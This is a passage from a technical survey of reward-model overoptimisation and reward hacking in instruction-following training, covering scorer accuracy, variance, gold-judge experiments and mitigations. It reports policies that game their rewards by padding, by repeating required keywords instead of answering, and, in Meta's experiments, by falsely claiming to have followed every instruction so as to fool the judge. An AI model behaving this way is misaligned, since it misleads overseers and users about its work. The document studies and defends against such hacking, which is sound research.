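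Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same material with random sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent across the five runs. Combining verdicts from several runs can reduce this problem. In *IF-RewardBench*, taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.42 to 0.48.

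None of these benchmarks tests a scorer's gradient. As explained earlier, two scorers can agree on every real response and still have different gradients.

### Does the credit land on the right words?

A scorer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might mark the rude mortgage answer as unfriendly because text in capitals looks like shouting. The verdict would be correct, but the scorer would attribute the unfriendliness to every word instead of to "LOOK IT UP YOURSELF."

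The most direct check is span agreement, which compares the words the scorer picks out with the words people marked as deciding the verdict. Suppose people mark a rude sentence of five tokens, and the scorer marks eight tokens, including four of those five. Half of the scorer's tokens are correct, and it has found 80% of the tokens it should have found. Wang and colleagues calculated such figures for Text2Grad, but used GPT-4o's marks instead of people's.

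*Rubrics to Tokens* gives selected examples instead. In one, the response is required to state that human emissions are the main cause of recent global warming, but it attributes the warming to natural changes in solar activity. The discriminator marks the false statement. This example shows that the discriminator can locate a mistake in meaning as well as a forbidden word, but it doesn't show how often the discriminator does so.

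Another check is to change the marked words and see whether the verdict changes. If $S$ is the set of $k$ tokens with the most credit and $y'_S$ is the response after editing them, the effect is

$$\Delta_S=R(x,y)-R(x,y'_S).$$

Researchers can compare this with the effect of editing $k$ tokens chosen at random. Deleting words may leave a broken sentence, which alone may lower the score, so a fluent replacement is a better test. In the example about global warming, replacing the passage about solar activity with one about human emissions should turn a failure into a success.

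If the scorer itself judges the edited text, the check shows only that the credit describes the scorer's behaviour, including its mistakes. An independent judge is needed to show that those words really broke the constraint.

If the scorer is differentiable, the same edits can also test the linear approximation. A developer would replace one token with another, measure the change in the score, and compare it with the change the gradient predicts.

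The last check is to train a policy with the weights on the wrong words. If the policy does just as well, the choice of words didn't matter. It did matter for DATC, which fell below GRPO with shuffled weights, and for RTT, where random weights left the policy worse on IFEval than before training.

Few researchers seem to run any of these checks. Among the token-credit methods described so far, only Text2Grad appears to have published figures for span agreement. DATC, RTT and CoCA have controls with shuffled or random weights. None of the methods seems to have a replacement check scored by an independent judge, although RTT's data would suit one. The decisive words are known in the examples that GPT-5.2 edited to break a constraint, so researchers could set some of these examples aside and test whether the discriminator finds those words.

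### Does the trained policy follow instructions better?

Research on training for instruction following commonly uses four benchmarks. The last column shows the best result *Rubrics to Tokens* reports for any of its three policies, measured as the percentage of instructions followed completely.

| Benchmark | Constraints | Checked by | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar ones, such as length, format and forbidden words | Programs | 85.2 |
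| IFBench | Less familiar ones, such as avoiding a particular letter | Programs | 34.7 |
| MulDimIF | A wide range of categories | Programs | 76.8 |
| AdvancedIF | Rubrics written by experts, for single requests, conversations and system prompts | A judge model | 48.4 |

The name IFBench can cause confusion, because a different benchmark with the same name tests judges.

The best of these small policies, which have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, has about 15 points left to gain on IFEval and much more on IFBench. The strongest models of late 2026 probably score closer to the maximum.

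The highest achievable score on AdvancedIF may be well below 100%, because its judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that responses meet, a perfect response to an instruction with seven criteria would pass only 70% of the time. Counting only complete successes also ignores many of the criteria that a policy meets. Before training, Qwen3-4B met 79% of AdvancedIF's individual criteria but met all the criteria for an instruction only 44% of the time.

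The MulDimIF results need particular caution because the training data in *Rubrics to Tokens* includes examples from MulDimIF. The policies also improved most on this benchmark. With RTT, Qwen3-4B gained 20.7 points on MulDimIF, compared with 1.8 on IFEval, 3.7 on IFBench and 3.2 on AdvancedIF. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same training prompts raised its MulDimIF score by only 0.4 points, so seeing the prompts wasn't enough to produce the larger gain. Reinforcement learning trained the policy against the scoring rules, and the policy may have learned to satisfy these kinds of constraints without becoming much better at others.

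### Why the evaluating judge has to be different

A policy can raise its score by writing better text or by writing text that the scorer overrates. *GRADE* uses the same scorer for training and for the final test, so both look like progress. An exact program is safer to use for both because it makes few errors for the policy to exploit.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Language models may favour text that resembles their own, and Lee and colleagues suggest this may have affected Qwen3.5-4B's score, since it was judging responses from a model in the same family. Two preference models trained on the same comparisons could also share mistakes. For soft constraints, the most convincing check is still ratings by people who don't know which model wrote which response.

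### Does a more accurate scorer train a better policy?

Early evidence suggested that a scorer that does better on a benchmark might not train a better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best scorers, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning.

One use of a scorer is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the scorer picks one, with no training involved. Malik and colleagues tested 113 scorers this way, with 16 responses per prompt. A scorer's average score on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked across seven benchmarks, although the relationship was weaker for IFEval. Wen and colleagues had 15 judges choose among eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The judges' scores on *IF-RewardBench* were a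 better predictor of how well they chose than their scores on older benchmarks.

Training gave a less clear result. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy using PPO with 17 different preference models. Weak scorers tended to train worse policies, but scorers with benchmark results from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring ones trained poor policies when they came from a different starting model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

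All 17 scorers used the same tokens as the policy. A shared vocabulary, which most gradient methods require, is therefore not enough to make a scorer suitable for a policy.

A weak judge can also be useful if developers average and filter its ratings before training. The checklist experiments got good results this way with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

### Why the scorer must separate the policy's own responses

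Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one scorer gives two answers to a mortgage question 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The scorers are equally accurate, but the policy may learn from them at very different speeds.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why. Imagine that the policy chooses between whole responses and gives response $j$ the probability $p_j$. As with the choice between tokens earlier, the exact policy gradient for that response is $p_j(R_j-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average score. Adding up the sizes of these gradients gives

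$$\sum_j p_j\,|R_j-\bar R|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_j p_j\,(R_j-\bar R)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scorer gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to generate, the gradient must be small, no matter how accurate the scorer is.

Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that starts small doesn't grow quickly during training. For ordinary language models, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores at the start, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to raising true quality as well as the scorer's own rating.

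The variance also depends on the policy, so the best scorer for one policy may be a poor one for another. A scorer might separate polite text from rude text very well, but a policy that is always polite would get nearly the same score for everything it writes.

They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treating the preference model ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They trained five scorers on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of examples that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the trained scorers, the squeezed version and ArmoRM, all adjusted to a common scale.

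| Scorer | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer never ranked two responses wrongly, but it improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate scorers. Training on a less accurate scorer worked better than training on ArmoRM for the first couple of passes through the data, but with longer training its gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

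After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from six scorers, one of them built as an extreme case, so the negative one doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment with public scorers, the highest-variance scorer produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

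The argument is weaker for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores, unlike the form of REINFORCE used in the main experiment. With two responses, GRPO turns scores of 0.51 and 0.49 into advantages of +1 and −1, just as it would scores of 1 and 0. But the division also magnifies random errors, so if a judge's ratings vary by 0.02 from one run to the next, the update will largely reflect noise.

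GRPO also provides no training signal when all the scores are equal, which can happen with all-or-nothing scoring even if every verdict is correct. Coarse ratings cause ties as well. In Lail and Markham's tests on five skills, GPT-5.4 produced ties in 20.4% of cases with one rating per response and in 4.5% with the average of eight. Averaging therefore helps to separate responses as well as rank them correctly.

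Before training, a developer can test the scorer by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the policy and scoring them. The scores show how widely the scorer separates the responses and how many prompts would give no signal. If people or a trusted judge label the same responses, the developer also learns how accurate the scorer is on the text it will rate first. These measurements can't cover the text the policy will write after training has changed the policy.

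## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a learned scorer?

A scorer is trained on a limited set of responses and is most reliable on similar text. Optimising the policy against it favours whatever text scores highest, which may be unlike the scorer's training data. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the scorer overrates them, and the policy update reinforces both. After enough training, the text can get worse even as its score rises.

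### How selection favours mistakes

Even if a scorer's mistakes are random and average out to zero, it will overrate the responses that score highest. Suppose a score $S$ is the sum of a response's true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality of responses with score $s$ as

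$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of a high score is error on average. For example, if both variances are 1 and the policy writes 100 answers to the mortgage instruction, the highest-scoring answer will have an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only about 1.8.

This effect makes scores too optimistic, but average quality still rises with the score, so further optimisation isn't harmful. Quality falls only if the scorer's errors get worse as the text changes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI think this happens mainly when responses no longer resemble the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when answers are already too long. The researchers had seen policies write very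 long answers where a short one would have been better.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, provide more direct evidence for this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using another copy of the model as the scorer and Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. At intervals they fine-tuned the scorer on Opus's assessments of the policy's latest stories. They then retrained the policy from scratch with each saved version of the scorer. All the versions agreed with Opus about equally well at first, but after several hundred steps the later versions agreed with it more than the earlier ones did. Only the earliest version, which had learned solely from the untrained policy's stories, failed to bring the policy up to the level reached by training directly on Opus's scores. The later versions had also learned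 from more assessments, so the kind of text they learned from may not be the only reason they did better.

### The curves from 2022

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people, so Gao and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge, the more trusted evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the scorers with best-of-$n$ sampling and with PPO.

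Even without training, best-of-$n$ sampling changes which text comes out, and the resulting KL divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold judge's average score starts at zero, the results fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement.

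For best-of-$n$ sampling with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true reward is $d(1-0.25d)$. Its slope is $1-0.5d$, so it peaks at $d=2$. This example also assumes that the scorer's own score equals $d$, which is a simplification, though the scores in the experiments did eventually grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Responses to choose from | Scorer's score | True reward |
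|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady progress, but the response the scorer rates highest out of 24 million is no better than one chosen at random.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

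The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

However, the gold judge was itself a model, so the curves show the effect of one model imperfectly imitating another and leave out any disagreement between the gold judge and people. The researchers also assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, which is a less safe assumption for the models of 2026. They warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

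### What later research has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a separate scorer, such as DPO, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Training directly on preferences therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why quality rises with the square root of the KL divergence at first. They treat the true quality of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

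$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and $p$ is the share of all responses that would be candidates for a given prompt.

The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log n$, which gives the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others.

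More data raises this second limit very slowly. Even with $p=1$, the most favourable case, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. Doubling its value at 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each scorer, they found the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. With the smallest scorer, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and did not train a policy.

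Their theory explains why improvement stops but not why quality then falls. It assumes an ideal scorer that gives each response its expected quality based on the comparisons. With such a scorer, the average score always equals the average true quality, so further optimisation never lowers quality. But real scorers also give high scores to unfamiliar responses that the data provide no information about. The decline in the 2022 curves is therefore an experimental finding that still lacks a full explanation.

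Over-optimisation also does not always follow a smooth, predictable curve. When Ye and Benton used a judge with no extra training as the scorer, Opus's ratings of the stories rose and then fell within a few hundred steps. The timing varied between runs that differed only in random seed. At best, this training achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on Opus's scores. The figure was 39% in a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans. In another run on stories, quality dropped sharply around step 700, when the responses became extremely long and switched languages.

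A scorer trained to output only Opus's numerical rating led to over-optimisation within 200 steps, even after each update with fresh ratings. A scorer trained on the same number of Opus's full written assessments was much more robust.

### When the judge is too generous

Rubrics divide quality into separate criteria, which makes it easier to see where a judge goes wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, evaluated the results as a panel.

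Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field. The training score rose sharply with GPT-4o-mini as the judge while the panel's score levelled off, but the two scores rose together when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had started to mark as met since the previous check but that all three panel members rejected.

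| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria rejected by the panel, medical | Newly credited criteria rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising percentages probably overstate how much the exploitation grew. Some criteria become newly credited only because the policy's answers or the judge's verdicts vary from one check to the next. Once real improvement slows, these chance changes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, and a generous judge gets many of them wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

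Results on HealthBench, which the researchers didn't use for training, confirm that the policy got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B it was still improving at the end of training.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response hadn't stated. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related point or the general topic instead of the specific point required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were similar and hardly changed during training. The policy could produce more of what the judge already overrated, so it didn't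 have to discover strange new text.

Instructions about format often have several parts. In an example from He and colleagues, a rubric about hiking in the Ozarks requires each trail name to be in a bold, italic and underlined header. The headers in the response are only bold, and a human expert marks the criterion as failed. If a judge accepted bold alone, the policy would get no extra reward for adding italics and underlining.

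Outside controlled experiments, a policy may exploit several of a judge's biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when the exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore add known biases to a judge so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

### When the rubric leaves something out

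A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's models compare the original model with the policy trained against the stronger judge on medical questions. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check a fact or confirm that something was absent. During training, the policy rose from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second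 kind.

A rubric encourages padding when few of its criteria penalise wrong or unnecessary content, because each additional fact or disclaimer may satisfy another criterion. Responses became much longer during training and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had a single training run. Changing the balance of the criteria and training again would better test whether the rubric caused these changes.

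### When the constraints are met but the task isn't

Exact checks have the same weakness if they cover only part of the instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Programs checked the constraints, but the reward did not measure how well the model did the task itself.

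| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The model became much better at meeting constraints, but its score for general requests fell by more than a third. In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The instruction also sets a minimum length, lists words to include and asks for highlighted sections. The response repeats the required words in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. This can happen even if the programs make no mistakes, because the reward doesn't measure whether the response answers the question.

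Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint conflicts with the task. The researchers give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-4.1 rated the original model's responses higher when the constraints were hidden from it, but this test is unfair to the trained model because GPT-4.1 may mark a response down for obeying a constraint it can't see. The fall on AlpacaEval is better evidence, because that benchmark consists of general requests without such constraints. Scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

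A policy can also get high scores from a judge model by adding text that says it followed the instructions, instead of following them. In early experiments at Meta, He and colleagues found that their policy added statements that it had followed all the instructions, sometimes with long evaluations of its own work, and that these misled the judge into giving high scores. A judge model reads such statements as part of the text it is evaluating, whereas a program that counts words would ignore what they claim.

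The policy exploited an untuned Llama 4 Maverick judge more easily than a version fine-tuned on human verdicts. The fine-tuned judge also agreed with people more often, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.52. The researchers give examples of these failures but don't report how common they were.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, so padding may be worse when the model being trained is small.

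### Is the scorer's gradient riskier than its score?

A gradient shows which changes to the text would raise the score fastest, whether or not they would improve the text. The gradient also depends on how the scorer treats vectors between real tokens, which it was not trained on. A method that uses the gradient might therefore find the scorer's weaknesses sooner than one that relies on sampling.

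Experiments with images give this concern some support. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning by backpropagating the reward through an image generator. The survey adds that directly optimising an imperfect reward model can be risky. *GARDO* (2025) describes how image generators exploit scorers by producing extreme colour saturation or visual noise. In a text experiment described earlier, strong gradient guidance made TESS 2 write mostly dashes, which its reward model still scored highly.

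But failures like these also happen without a gradient. The Tülu model learned to repeat required words when trained only on the programs' results, and Meta's policy learned to claim compliance when trained on a judge's verdicts. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning and direct gradient methods are both vulnerable, and that the generator ends up producing only a small range of images.

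There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. With the same scorer and KL penalty, both approaches maximise the same objective, so they have the same optimum, as in the comparison of DRAKES with policy gradients. Any difference must come from the path training takes before reaching that optimum.

REINFORCE and the straight-through estimator take the policy along fairly similar paths. In both methods, the average push on a candidate token is proportional to its probability, so neither quickly promotes a token that the policy almost never uses. For example, if the scorer overrates a token that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some position, REINFORCE with 16 responses per step would sample it there about once every 60 steps and then make a large update. The straight-through estimator would make a small update at every step. If its linear estimate of the score were correct,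 the two methods would have the same effect on average.

When the straight-through estimate is wrong, as it was for "hi" in the greeting example, it may move the policy towards tokens that improve neither the text nor the score. If the scorer receives mixtures of tokens instead of real ones, it may give a high score to a vector that no text could produce.

Methods that use the gradient only to weight GRPO carry less of this risk, because the actual score still decides whether a response becomes more or less likely. But they could still speed up exploitation. If a response scored well because it claimed to follow every instruction, the gradient might give those words the most weight. People strongly preferred DATC's answers to GRPO's, so that comparison showed no sign of this.

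As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison on text between using a scorer's gradient and using only its scores, with the same scorer, equal KL divergence and an independent gold judge. *GRADE* used no gold judge, and the earlier comparisons on speech and DNA didn't match the methods for KL divergence either. But DiffRO was more stable than GRPO on speech, and DRAKES produced more natural DNA sequences than policy gradients, so using the gradient isn't always worse.

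Matching KL divergence might not be enough. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement and the same over-optimisation. The results were much more similar at equal scores from the scorer, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisers. A policy can change a lot without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect on it. A fair test of gradient access should therefore also compare true quality at equal scores.

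The larger risk may come from the choice of scorer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that when the real feedback isn't differentiable, even if it is accurate, a developer who wants a gradient has to train a differentiable stand-in. If the task is to meet a word limit, for example, the policy could learn to exploit the stand-in's counting mistakes. A developer might also have to replace a judge that reasons in writing with a scorer that outputs only a number, a type that Ye and Benton found less robust.

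### Why a linear forecast can miss the decline

A gradient can also serve as a forecast of whether the next update will help. Ye and Benton tested how well such forecasts predict true quality. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one training step makes to the policy's parameters, and $J_{\text{exp}}$ is the average score from the expert (Opus), then to a first approximation

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\nabla J_{\text{exp}}(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

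They estimated the gradient on the right by replacing the scorer's scores with Opus's in the policy-gradient formula. They then summed the predictions over a training run and compared the total with Opus's actual ratings. The predictions overestimated the improvement, and most were positive even while the ratings were falling. They turned negative around step 560, but the predicted drop was much smaller than the real one.

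Ye and Benton suggest that quality can fall much more suddenly than it rises. Once a policy starts producing incoherent, invented or extremely long text, its ratings can collapse within a few steps, and a slope measured just before the collapse gives little warning.

Sampling may be another reason. The researchers appear to have used the same responses to calculate each update and to predict its effect. An update changes the probabilities of those particular responses, so a prediction based on them will overestimate the improvement. Each step used only 64 responses, so this bias could be large.

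This forecast uses Opus's actual scores for real responses and approximates only the effect of changing the policy's parameters. When a policy is trained by backpropagating through the scorer, the estimates also rely on a linear approximation of the score itself, which adds another source of error. DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO is less reassuring because it relies on estimates of this second kind.

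Agreement between the scorer and the expert wasn't a reliable warning sign either. In later rounds of training with a rubric, Opus's ratings of the stories sometimes fell even though they still correlated positively with the scorer's.

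## Which safeguards limit over-optimisation, and how well do they work?

Some safeguards reduce the flaws in the scorer, while others, such as a KL penalty, only limit how far a policy can exploit them.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers usually apply the KL penalty to each token, while the score usually arrives only at the end of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a token as roughly $\beta$ times the gap between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. A token that has become ten times as likely as under the reference model therefore receives a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains that without such a penalty, a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the scorer's errors.

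The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it treats a real improvement and a scorer's mistake alike. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by a number proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the scorer overrates one by 0.5. The overrated answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=0.5$, and 148 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ weakens this false preference, along with the preference for answers that are better, in the same way.

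In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, changing the KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold judge's score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge for this reason, and notes that some recent large training runs omit it. At least one of those runs used rule-based rewards, which give a policy less to exploit than a learned scorer does.

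A variation called reference resets periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds would give each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(iR/\beta)$, the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of $\beta/i$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless reports experiments in which resets did better than lowering the penalty on that schedule, which did better than a fixed penalty. The researchers think resets help by keeping the policy near the good region reached in the previous round. However, according to the formula, the pull towards the original model weakens with every reset.

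### Using several scorers

If several scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Suppose each of $k$ scorers has errors with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

In the earlier example, where quality and error both had a variance of 1, half of a high score was error. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would reduce the error share to 20%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 38%, and adding more scorers could not bring it below 33%.

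Scorers trained on the same comparisons have correlated errors because they learn from the same accidental patterns. If the longer answer usually won, each scorer may learn to reward length, whatever its random starting point. According to the title of one study cited in *Rubric Dropout*, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Taking the lowest score is stricter than averaging. If three scorers give an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63 but the lowest score is 0.2, so the policy has to score well on all three. But a single mistaken low score then gives a good answer a low reward. This may be acceptable with rubric judges, which tend to accept too much. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%.

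They also argue that judges' mistakes come from general limits of rubric grading, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. But both models come from OpenAI. Similar proportions also don't show whether the two judges fail on the same responses, which determines how much a second judge helps.

When developers train with gradients from a group of scorers, averaging the scores also averages the gradients, while taking the minimum uses only the gradient from the scorer that gave the lowest score. Most gradient methods would require every scorer in the group to share the policy's vocabulary.

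*Rubric Dropout* gets some of the variety of an ensemble from one judge and one rubric by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The judge uses the same remaining criteria for every response to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge.

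| Qwen3-8B | Medical, best gold score | Medical, late in training | Science, best gold score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. It needs no extra calls to the judge. When 60% of the criteria were removed, the medical score late in training was slightly lower than with the full rubric. Dropout is also less effective when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further. Each setting had only one training run.

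### Using programs for what they can check

A policy can't persuade a program that a 70-word answer has 49 words. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, therefore divide the work. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B judges everything else after reasoning in writing. The reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\big(\text{Code}(y,C_h)+\text{LLM}(y,C_s)\big),$$

where $C_h$ and $C_s$ are the hard and soft constraints. Each term is 1 only if the response meets all the constraints of its type. A friendly mortgage answer that is too long would score 0.5.

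The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote the checking programs, and the researchers found almost no errors in them. Training raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 68.4% to 84.5%. The researchers also trained the same model with parts of the reward missing.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
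|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft ones | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Using programs instead of the judge to check hard constraints added 2 to 3 points on each benchmark. *Instructions are all you need* reports a similar effect for a trained classifier. Without the programs, its 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy scored 4.2 points lower on IFEval and 2.4 points lower on FollowBench.

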